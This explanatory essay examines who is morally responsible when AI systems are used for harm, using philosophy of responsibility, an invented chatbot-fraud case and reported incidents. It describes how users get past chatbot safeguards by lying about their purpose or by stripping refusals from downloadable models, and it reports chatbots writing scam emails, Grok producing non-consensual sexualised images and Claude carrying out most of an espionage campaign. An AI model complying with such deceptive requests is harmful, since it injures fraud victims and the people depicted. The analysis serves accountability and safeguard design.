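# Who is morally responsible when AI is used to do harm: clear cases, failed safeguards and jailbreaks

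## What makes someone morally responsible for a harm

When someone uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do harm, blame may fall on that person, on the company that built the system, on the business that offered it to the public, or on several of them at once. Which of them deserves it is a question of moral responsibility, a subject philosophers had written about extensively long before computers existed. Courts face a related question when they decide who must pay for a harm or be punished for it. Their answers are useful evidence, but a person can owe money without deserving blame, or deserve blame without having broken any law.

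Most of the cases concern large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own. Companies fit these models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a system from helping with harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring conversations, and banning accounts. A safeguard failure occurs when the system gives harmful help anyway, whether or not anyone was trying to cause it. A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to make the system do what its safeguards exist to prevent.

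The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer offers a product that runs on the model. These are often the same company, but a shop or school may put its own name on a chatbot that runs on somebody else's model. The user gives the system its instructions. The victim suffers the harm and is sometimes also the user, as in cases of self-harm. Third parties include people who publish or sell jailbreaks.

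### One crash and several senses of "responsible"

Suppose Maria lends her car to her neighbour Tom, and Tom hits a cyclist, who breaks an arm. Asked who is responsible, one person may name Tom, another Maria, and a third Tom's employer. These answers may be compatible, because "responsible" has several senses. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these senses by starting from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and spelling out what each part can mean. For "is responsible for", they borrow four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

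Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since an actor need only be a cause of the harm, not the sole or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that contribution. Tom's driving and Maria's loan both pass. The test also works in cases where asking "would it have happened anyway?" gives the wrong answer. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two snipers whose bullets pierce the same victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, but each shot was enough to kill, so each is a cause. An AI company that replies "the user would have found this elsewhere" has therefore not shown that its system played no causal part, though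 it may have shown something about how much difference the system made.

A person can cause a harm and be completely innocent. Beckers gives the examples of a train driver who hits a car crossing the tracks illegally, and a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit.

Role-responsibility concerns the duties people have before any harm occurs. Maria had a duty to keep her brakes in order and to warn Tom of faults, and Tom had a duty to watch the road. They would have had these duties even if nobody had ever been hurt. People use "responsibility" in this sense when they say that a developer "has a responsibility" to test its safeguards, and they are not yet blaming the developer for anything. Porter and colleagues add that an assigned duty can itself be a bad one. It should be clear, suit the circumstances, be within the actor's power and not conflict with the actor's other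 duties. A manager who told an engineer to deliver on time regardless of safety would be assigning a duty that conflicts with the engineer's other duties.

A person or company is legally liable when a court can punish them or order them to pay. For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. In negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. But a defendant can sometimes be liable without being at fault. If Tom was driving carelessly while delivering parcels for his employer, the employer may have to compensate the cyclist for Tom's wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If the brakes left the factory defective, the manufacturer may have to pay under strict product liability, however careful it was.

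Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. A harm is attributable to someone who caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. It then makes sense to ask for that person's reasons. The person is accountable, meaning they deserve resentment, indignation or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. This is what most people mean by blameworthiness.

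These senses build on one another, but only as necessary conditions. A person must have been a cause of a harm to be morally responsible for it, but tracing the causes produces only a list of candidates. Identifying whose job it was to prevent the harm does not settle the question either, because that person may have done the job well.

"A" and "O" need to be specified with the same care. "A" may be an individual or an institution. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) observes that companies generally count as moral agents. Porter and colleagues accept this in a modest form, in which a company's responsibility ultimately reduces to that of the people in it. "O" may be the final injury, or a decision or omission years earlier. A developer might be fully responsible for releasing a product with a weakness it knew about, but only partly responsible,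 or not at all, for the fraud that a stranger committed with it. Two people who argue about whether "the company is responsible" may therefore be thinking of different occurrences.

### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness has two standard conditions. A person must be able to direct her own behaviour (the control condition) and to grasp the considerations that bear on it (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these conditions through Hart back to Aristotle. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff illustrates them with two guests who each break a vase but are not to blame. One guest knocks the vase over because a running child crashes into him, so he lacks control. The other opens a door onto a vase that someone has just put behind it. He controls his arm but has no reason to expect a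 vase there.

Whether someone has the control needed for responsibility depends on the particular act or omission. Porter and colleagues imagine a collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The remote operator sees the danger, but the connection drops before she can change course. Her failure to steer is not attributable to her, but if she could have warned the other crew by radio and did not, that omission may well be. Likewise, a developer can fairly be asked to answer for how it trains the model, what safeguards it adds, when it releases the product and how it responds to warnings, because it controls these things. It does not control what a stranger types or does with the reply.

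It is harder to say what someone must know to be responsible for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button on a wall, which starts the treadmill Mary is standing on and breaks her arm. Four kinds of awareness seem to matter: that he is starting an occupied treadmill, that this is wrong or at least has the features that make it wrong, that someone may get hurt, and that he could do something else instead. Philosophers dispute the details of each, and the dispute over what harm he must foresee bears directly on AI. Some hold that John must have foreseen the exact kind of harm that occurred, a broken arm, while others hold that he need only have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. No developer can foresee a particular user's scheme, so on the strict view developers would hardly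 ever be to blame for misuse. The looser view seems more plausible, and on that view a developer that expects some of its customers to be fraudsters meets the foresight requirement.

A person can be morally responsible for a harm without having been certain that their act would cause it. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. The man had no good grounds for thinking the powder was arsenic, so he did not, strictly, know it was, but he is just as guilty. Likewise, the fact that chatbots are often wrong does not excuse a user who relies on one for instructions on how to hurt someone.

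### Ignorance that is itself a fault

John might say he thought the button was a light switch. Normally that would excuse him, but not if he had thrown away the manual unread or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". His ignorance would then be culpable, because he should have found out what the button did. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure to find out a "benighting act". Similarly, if Maria's brake pedal had felt soft for weeks and she never had it checked, not knowing that the brakes were about to fail does not excuse her.

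Michael Zimmerman first put forward a serious argument that this seemingly common-sense view excuses far more people than common sense allows. A person who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and she is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which she was to blame. If she was ignorant then too, we must trace her blame back further, and we can stop only at a moment when she did something while consciously believing it to be wrong, all things considered. Most careless people have no such moment in their past, so the argument implies that they are blameless.

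Few philosophers accept the conclusion, but they disagree about where the argument fails. Alexander Guerrero thinks that being aware of a real risk of doing wrong can be enough for blame, even without a settled belief that the act is wrong. William FitzPatrick thinks people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity, even if they never saw these as faults. Others think awareness isn't needed at all, and that it is enough that the person should have known and could have known. George Sher supports this view with the case of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car for what is normally a short school pick-up, gets caught up in a dispute with the school, and forgets the dog for hours. Most people blame her, even though she bore the dog no ill will and didn't realise she was putting it at risk.

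The dispute makes little difference for a company that suspected a weakness in its safeguards and chose not to look. On most of these views, it is already at fault because it was aware of the risk or lacked curiosity about it. The dispute matters much more when the danger never occurred to the company. The company is then to blame only if "should and could have known" is a sound basis for blame and two further conditions are met. The harm must have been foreseeable, so that a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected something of the kind. Finding out about the danger must also have been part of due care, which means the precautions one could reasonably demand given the risk and the burden of taking them.

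### Excuse and justification

Duff also uses a car example, in which a woman comes home to find her parked car badly damaged and the driver who hit it standing there. She should not blame him straight away, but she can expect an explanation, and could criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. Duff calls this first stage answerability. Whether the driver deserves blame comes second and depends on his answer.

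A driver who hits another car may offer a justification, such as that a small boy ran into the road and steering into the car was the only way to miss him. If so, the driver did the right thing, despite the damage. Or he may offer an excuse, such as that he looks after his own car but its steering suddenly failed. If so, he had no good reason to cause the damage, but he was not at fault. In both cases he admits that he hit the car. He would be denying this if he said that somebody else hit it, or that he was not acting at all because a fit nobody could have predicted had left him unconscious at the wheel.

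A true explanation may not justify or excuse the harm. If a driver swerved to spare a snail, his reason was too weak to justify the damage. If his steering failed because he never had it checked, his ignorance of the fault was culpable and doesn't excuse him.

A developer who says "The product does far more good than harm, and no safeguard is perfect" is attempting a justification, while one who says "We tested for everything anyone could have expected, and this attack was new" is attempting an excuse. The justification needs evidence about the balance of benefit and risk, and the excuse needs evidence about what the company did and what anyone knew at the time. A company that slides from one to the other has established neither. Philosophers disagree about where the border between them lies. In *Justifications and Excuses*, the philosopher Marcia Baron considers a disputed case, a person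 who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief and who may be justified or merely have an excuse. The dispute hardly matters for deciding whether to blame someone, because either a good justification or a good excuse averts blame.

Duff also points out that someone can be morally answerable without proof of fault. A person who walks off with someone else's umbrella owes an explanation even if he mistook it for his own. By the same reasoning, a company whose system contributed to a serious harm owes an account of what happened before anyone has shown that it did wrong, and asking for that account is not yet an accusation.

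### Intending, foreseeing and neglecting

In his influential 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson observed that people resent an injury done out of malice or contempt in a way they do not resent the same injury done by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he saw blame as largely a response to the attitude that an action shows towards others.

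Tom intends the harm if he aims at the cyclist. He foresees it without intending it if he wants only to get past and knows that he will hit her on the way. He is reckless if he realises that he might hit her and takes the chance without good reason. He is negligent if he is reading a message and never notices her, when a careful driver would have. Other things being equal, he is less to blame in each case than in the one before. Criminal law often doesn't cover negligence. Under the English statute that Duff cites, a person who breaks a vase through mere carelessness may be morally at fault but has not committed criminal damage, which requires intention, knowledge or recklessness.

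Some philosophers think people are not morally responsible for negligence, because a negligent person did not choose to endanger anyone. In *What Does It Say About Me*, Greenberg compares the replies of Hart and Joseph Raz, who both base responsibility for negligence on the person's capacities. Roughly, someone who fails to take care is responsible for that failure if they were able to take care, but not if they lacked the ability.

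In the typical case of deliberate misuse, the user intends the harm and the developer does not. But the developer's lack of intent doesn't settle whether it is responsible. A developer with millions of users can be practically certain that some of them will try to misuse its product, even if it has no idea which ones. Whether releasing the product anyway is reckless, or no different from selling cars or kitchen knives, depends on how grave the likely harm is and what the developer did to prevent it.

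Two companies may be equally careless and, by luck, only one of them has a customer who commits an atrocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman denies that the consequences of a wrong decision add to the blame for making it. If he is right, the two companies are equally blameworthy, though only one has victims to compensate.

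### Whether the AI system can be to blame

The AI system is missing from the list of parties because most authors do not think that present systems can deserve blame. Porter and colleagues exclude them because they cannot choose to act otherwise, and so are not voluntary actors. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that other sceptics think these systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that only a being that can commit itself to a course of action and regard the action as its own can be responsible. On this view, responsibility requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker, unlike a thermometer's reading, which means nothing to the thermometer. A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is and picks one at random according to those probabilities, and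 Keshet denies that a random draw is a choice.

The philosopher Hannah Altehenger and her co-authors, by contrast, argue that the behaviour of some AI systems can show "quality of will", good or ill regard for others, and that such systems can therefore be blameworthy in the attributability sense. Many regard free will as a precondition of responsibility. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks the way to find out whether a system has it is to ask whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with goals, real alternatives and control over what it does. He does not claim that any current system has free will. The fact that a system's parts are mechanical does not settle the question, since human cells are mechanical too. This is a fair reply to Keshet, whose argument relies heavily on how the machinery works.

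Whether a machine can be blamed matters less than one might expect for judging the people involved. An employee's guilt does not clear a manager who ignored the warnings, and a blameworthy machine would not clear its makers either. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr worries that talk of machine responsibility makes it easier for companies to dodge their own. A harder problem arises if neither the system nor any person is a fit target of blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

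### The order of the judgement

A judgement about a particular case should begin with what the system produced, what the safeguard did, and what each party knew or could have found out at the time. Control and knowledge both depend on these facts, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

The next step is to assess the user, whose purpose is usually plainest and whose act is closest to the harm. The developer, and the deployer if it is a separate business, should then be judged on their own conduct, including what they could foresee, what precautions they took and how they responded to warnings. This should happen before any comparison with the user, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them, and a user's obvious guilt does not show that the developer was careful.

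It makes sense only then to ask how the user's responsibility and the developer's affect each other. A user who deliberately defeats a safeguard is an intervening agent, someone whose free choice comes between an earlier act and the harm, and that may weaken the case against the developer. But the developer may still be complicit, which means responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The last step is to divide responsibility and decide whether each party should be punished or owes compensation, an apology or a better safeguard.

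## Finding out what the safeguard did and what each party knew

We could read an accurate headline saying that a chatbot helped a man rob a pensioner and still know almost nothing about the company behind the chatbot. The company may have taken no precautions against fraud, or it may have taken good ones that the man worked hard to defeat. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson predicts that courts will have to examine low-level technical details to settle liability. Moral judgement depends on many of the same details.

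In an invented case, Neil wants a chatbot to write messages that will trick Joan, a 78-year-old pensioner, into sending him her savings. He says so, and the chatbot refuses. He asks again, and it refuses again. Then he lies, giving a respectable reason for wanting the messages, and the chatbot writes them. Neil sends them to Joan, who transfers £40,000. One company trained the model and runs the chatbot, so it is both developer and deployer.

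### The layers of safeguard

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters (2025) that a chatbot generally goes through three steps before it answers. Filters check the user's message before it reaches the model. The model then responds, and its training should make it decline harmful requests. More filters check the reply before it reaches the user.

Trained refusal is the least predictable of these. Developers train a model on examples and human feedback until it usually declines harmful requests, because they cannot just give it a list of forbidden acts. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI compared the process to training a dog. A model can therefore comply with a harmful request without anyone at the company having decided to allow it.

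Monitoring and account enforcement work more slowly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag worrying activity and trained staff who read the flagged conversations in context. The staff can close an account and ban the same user's other accounts, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In Neil's case, monitoring might have caught him after he had the messages but before Joan paid. Bans can fail too. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI said it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that she then opened another. Eight months after the ban, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

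Companies stack these measures because each has weaknesses that another may cover, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up all the way through the stack. If Neil got his messages, the model's training failed and the output filter either failed too or did not exist. An investigator should find out which, because a company that relied on one layer is in a different position from one that fitted four.

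### Five situations that people confuse

The harmful reply may look the same on the screen in all five of the following situations.

Sometimes no safeguard existed. A company may forbid a use in its terms without building anything to prevent it, or it may never have thought of the danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might even reinforce the belief, and said it was working on an update. In such cases, the question is why the company had not built a safeguard.

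Sometimes a safeguard fails on a plain request that takes no skill or cunning to make. Reuters tested six leading chatbots in 2025, and they mostly refused when a reporter openly asked for help defrauding old people. But Google's Gemini wrote a scam email when a reporter asked for one aimed at senior citizens, and xAI's Grok refused one such request, then granted it minutes later in a new conversation.

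A safeguard may also weaken over a long, ordinary conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2025 post that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might rightly point a user to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This can happen without the user planning it or even noticing it.

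A jailbreak is different because the user sets out to defeat the safeguard, as Neil did by lying. A quick look at the log of a long conversation may not show whether the safeguard weakened on its own or the user deliberately weakened it. The two sides in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, disagree about this.

Finally, someone may have removed the safeguard. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so that anyone can download and alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and that the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It would probably do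 little against fraud, since any model that can write a persuasive letter can write a deceptive one. The report finds it unclear who should be held responsible for harm done with a model modified in this way. The person who removed the refusals may never have met the person who later uses the altered copy.

| Situation | What it suggests about the user | What it suggests about the developer |
|---|---|---|
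| No safeguard existed | Little by itself; the user's purpose has to come from other evidence | It overlooked the danger or chose not to guard against it, and it matters which |
| It failed on a plain request | The user may have meant harm but did not have to trick the system | The safeguard failed at its basic task; ask what testing had shown |
| It weakened over a long ordinary conversation | Possibly no plan at all, and possibly distress | Ask whether it tested long conversations and when it learned of the weakness |
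| The user deliberately got around it | The user probably knew that the system was supposed to refuse | Much depends on how easy the trick was and whether the company knew of it |
| Someone removed it from a downloadable model | Whoever removed it acted deliberately; a later user may or may not have known | It could no longer monitor or repair the model, so look at the decision to release it |

Further facts can overturn these starting points. The Reuters reporters lied to chatbots about their purpose but meant no harm to anyone, so a jailbreak does not prove intent to harm. The line between a jailbreak and a safeguard that fails on a plain request can also be unclear. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, at first refused to write emails to deceive old people, then complied when the tester added a polite plea for help. The tester was certainly trying to get past a refusal, but calling this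 a jailbreak would make the safeguard seem stronger than it was. For judging the company, it is much closer to a failure on a plain request.

### What the AI added

Once we know how Neil got his messages, we can ask how much they contributed to Joan's loss. Did he send what the chatbot wrote? If he did, could he have produced something equally convincing without it, and would he have gone to the trouble?

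Experiments can help with the second of these questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent people deceptive emails and counted how many clicked on a link. Emails that an AI system wrote without human help got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. So the chatbot may only have saved Neil time if he is an expert fraudster, but if he writes clumsily, the fraud may have succeeded because of it. However, the researchers counted only clicks, and someone who clicks on a link won't necessarily hand over £40,000.

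Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding ran a trial closer to Joan's situation, in which about 11% of 108 elderly volunteers clicked on scam emails. The trial shows that chatbots can write scams that work on some older people, but not what the chatbots added, because all nine emails came from chatbots and the reporters had picked the ones most likely to succeed from several dozen.

Companies often reply that the same help was freely available elsewhere. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that blew up outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. Lazzaro (2025) pointed out in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* that he could have found the information by other means, since it came from the internet, but added that a chatbot removes "friction", the effort that puts some people off. Help should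 therefore count as available elsewhere only if this person, with his skill and patience, could have found it. Police had released some of Livelsberger's questions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the investigation could yet say how much the chatbot had contributed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related measure for downloadable models called marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. The measure is reasonable for a single release, but small additions can accumulate. If ten companies each release a model slightly more useful to fraudsters than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, even though fraudsters end up with much better tools.

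All this bears mainly on causal responsibility. If Neil's own messages would have worked just as well, the chatbot made little difference to Joan's loss, though it may still have been one of the causes, as with the two snipers who fire at once. Either way, Neil intended to take her savings. A large contribution from the chatbot would not show that the company intended or expected the fraud. It would matter somewhat to whether the company took due care, since a company has more reason to guard against uses of its product that make a criminal far more effective.

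### The evidence and who holds it

The most important evidence is the complete chat log, with dates, the model version, and any standing instructions from the deployer. An extract can badly mislead. If Joan's lawyer published only the final reply, the chatbot would seem to have written scams on demand, and if the company published only Neil's lie, nobody would see that he had already stated his real purpose twice. In one copyright case, the parties disputed how much to disclose. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the claimants' works, from a sample of 20 million. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), a judge upheld an order in January 2026 to produce the whole sample.

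Retyping Neil's messages into the chatbot is a poor substitute for reading the log. Reuters found that identical requests in separate conversations could produce opposite results, so a refusal today would not show that the system refused Neil. The model may also have changed since then, as Gemini did when Google retrained it after hearing from Reuters.

Other records show what the company knew. Its filters and monitoring systems may have flagged Neil's first two requests, but the company knew less if no employee read the flags than if an employee read and dismissed them. Internal test results and earlier warnings show whether it knew of the weakness, and their dates matter as much as their contents. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 was useful for drafting scam emails and that it had trained its models to refuse such malicious requests. The report shows that OpenAI knew of the general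 danger, but not that anyone knew of the particular gap that a later fraudster found. Similarly, OpenAI's post of August 2025 proves that OpenAI knew by then that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but only internal documents could show how much earlier it found out.

Published test results may also leave out a figure needed to judge how well a safeguard worked. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It did not give the starting rate, so a reader cannot tell how often the safeguard still failed.

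Joan has the messages she received, and her bank has a record of the payment. Neil's phone and computer may show what else he tried and what he told his friends. The company holds nearly all the other evidence, and outsiders cannot normally demand to see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems.

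*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way for courts to organise such evidence after a harm. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of how the developer, anyone who modified the model, the deployer and the user each contributed to the outcome. They would also treat the system's safety design as evidence of how much care its makers took. The graph should help stop an investigator from overlooking someone. But a system's design is only indirect evidence of what people knew, so the court would still need the company's documents.

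Courts can order a company to disclose chat logs. Victims' families and others are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, alleging negligence, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the killer's logs sealed. The Canadian Press reported that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the logs but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives.

The European Union (EU) has gone further in a new directive on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that an injured person can ask a court for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. The law firm CMS adds that the manufacturer may have to make the evidence easy to understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, National Law Review reports, the court will presume the product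 was defective. The directive would probably not help Joan even if she lived in the EU, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and money sent to a fraudster does not obviously fit any of these.

We can apply the idea behind this presumption to moral judgement, with some caution. If Neil's company claims it tested its safeguards thoroughly but will not show the tests to anyone, we may fairly reject that excuse, but we should not conclude that the tests were damning. Companies have good reasons to keep some records private, since logs contain users' secrets and a detailed account of a weakness could help others exploit it. Those reasons count against publishing the records, but much less against showing them in confidence to a court or an independent expert.

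### Changing one fact at a time

If the chatbot had written the messages when Neil first asked, he would be just as guilty, but the company could no longer say that he had deceived its system. If he had instead started a new conversation after the two refusals and opened with the lie, the model could not have seen the earlier requests that made his story doubtful, and its mistake would be easier to excuse. The company might still have been able to connect the two conversations. In 2026 OpenAI described brief safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another, but it used them for suicide, self-harm and harm to others and did not mention fraud.

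Suppose the conversation was the same, but a tester had told the company six months earlier that this kind of lie worked, and the company had ignored the report. This doesn't change how we should judge Neil, who knew nothing about the report. The company, however, can no longer claim that the trick was new. If the report had arrived the evening before, the company would have known of the weakness but had no realistic chance to fix it.

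Suppose instead that Neil had been telling the truth in his third message. He trains bank staff to recognise fraud, his first two requests were a clumsy attempt to get realistic examples, and a thief copied the messages from his laptop and sent them to Joan. The log would be identical. Neil might have been careless with his laptop, but he would not be a fraudster. Only evidence from outside the conversation could show this.

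The chatbot might have belonged to a shop that ran it on another company's model and switched off the output filter to save money. The shop would then have to explain a decision that the developer may not have known about. If Neil had used a downloaded model with its refusals removed, the inquiry would also have to cover whoever removed them and the developer's reasons for releasing the weights.

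Finally, suppose Neil had disliked the chatbot's messages and written his own. The safeguard would have failed just as badly, but the chatbot would have contributed to Joan's loss only if he had learned something from its messages. If Joan's bank had blocked the payment, she would have kept her £40,000, but Neil would still have tried to steal it and the company's precautions would have been no better.

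## Cases where responsibility is clear

Some cases are easy to judge once the facts are known. People may still argue about the right punishment, or about what somebody else should have done, but no well-informed person doubts that a particular person or company was to blame. In other cases, it is equally clear that nobody was to blame. Hard cases often differ from easy ones by a single fact, so studying the easy ones helps show which facts matter.

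### A competent adult who means harm

A Cybertruck rented by Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces, exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), he asked ChatGPT a series of questions about explosives the day before he rented the truck in Denver. Fortune (2025) reported that he shot himself just before the blast and left notes calling the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call" about the nation's troubles. Seven people nearby suffered minor injuries, according to PBS (2025).

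He was at least reckless about injuring bystanders, because he deliberately caused an explosion at the entrance of a working hotel, and any adult who does that realises that people nearby may get hurt. The authorities said that he did not intend to kill anyone else, as Information Age reported, so it would be wrong to call him a failed mass murderer. Distress that ends in suicide may lessen a person's blame, but he knew what he was doing, since he researched the explosion, drove to another state to carry it out and wrote notes explaining his purpose.

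None of this depends on what ChatGPT told him, but a judgement of OpenAI depends heavily on it. Lazzaro reported that OpenAI said the chatbot had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The experts the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Lazzaro that the techniques for keeping such systems safe were "still much too limited and brittle". That is a good reason for developers to be cautious, but it doesn't show that a safeguard failed here. Livelsberger asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question a chatbot should normally answer.

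In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia for allegedly making a business of defeating AI safeguards. In February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls their network Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members found customers' login details exposed in public sources, used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, then altered what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making forbidden material. Microsoft sorts the members into creators, who built the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users, who made images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

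These are allegations. The court issued a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, but such an order is made before trial and is not a conviction. Several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. The conduct Microsoft describes is wrong, but we cannot be sure that these four men did it. If they did, it is hard to think of an excuse. Someone who sells stolen access along with instructions for making sexual images of real people cannot suppose that his customers are honest. He may want only the money and feel no ill will towards any celebrity, but he knows what he is selling and could earn a living some other way.

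Others may have made mistakes too, but that would not make the network any less responsible. Some customers left their login details where strangers could find them, and one might ask whether Microsoft should have noticed the intruders sooner. Microsoft says that the abuse "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards". If so, that strengthens the case against the network, but it is little evidence of how good the safeguards were.

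In the third case, the AI did much more of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

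The people involved are no less guilty when the machine does more of the work. Human operators picked the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the final choice of what to take. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. A person who approves a break-in in two minutes has approved it as fully as one who deliberates all day. Responsibility would be harder to assign if Claude had chosen the targets itself.

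The operators also lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, which is strong evidence that they knew it was supposed to refuse. If they said they were serving their country, that defence would be much harder to make for stealing a private company's data than for spying on a foreign government, which some people think can be justified. Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and outsiders cannot check how it identified the group. But even if it named the wrong country, whoever ran the operation is just as guilty.

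Anthropic's responsibility is more debatable. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and it later improved its detection systems. It also defended releasing models that can be misused in this way, arguing that the same abilities are crucial for defending against attacks. This justification needs evidence that defenders gain more than attackers. The attackers' free choice to deceive Claude may weaken the case against Anthropic, but their guilt alone does not show that it does.

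### A company that knows and does not stop

Companies that build or offer AI systems rarely want them to hurt anyone, but a company can still be clearly to blame if it knows that its product does serious harm when users simply ask for it, could easily stop this, and lets it continue. The sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok around January 2026 are a good test case, partly because they do not fit these conditions perfectly.

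Elon Musk's company xAI develops the AI chatbot Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. From the spring of 2025, X users could ask the @Grok account to edit a picture, and the account would post the result in the same public thread. In July xAI installed a new image model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added a button that let users edit images they came across on X, including other people's photographs. Over the next few days, large numbers of users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people, many of them women and some of them children, into sexualised ones. The fullest public account of these events is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026; PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses).

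The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. AI Forensics, also a non-profit, examined over 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. More than half contained people wearing very little, and 2% showed people who appeared 18 or younger. The second count is only a rough guide to abuse, since some of those people may have been invented or may have consented to the images. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact numbers, but noted that the companies had not denied that such images existed.

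What users typed matters here. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who had deliberately got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that a picture and a few words were enough. Each account may be true of different users. But if many people discover within days that a few harmless-looking words can get past a safeguard, getting past it takes little skill. There is also evidence that Grok complied with undisguised requests. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites findings by Reuters that Grok made sexualised images of people even when users stated outright that those people had not consented.

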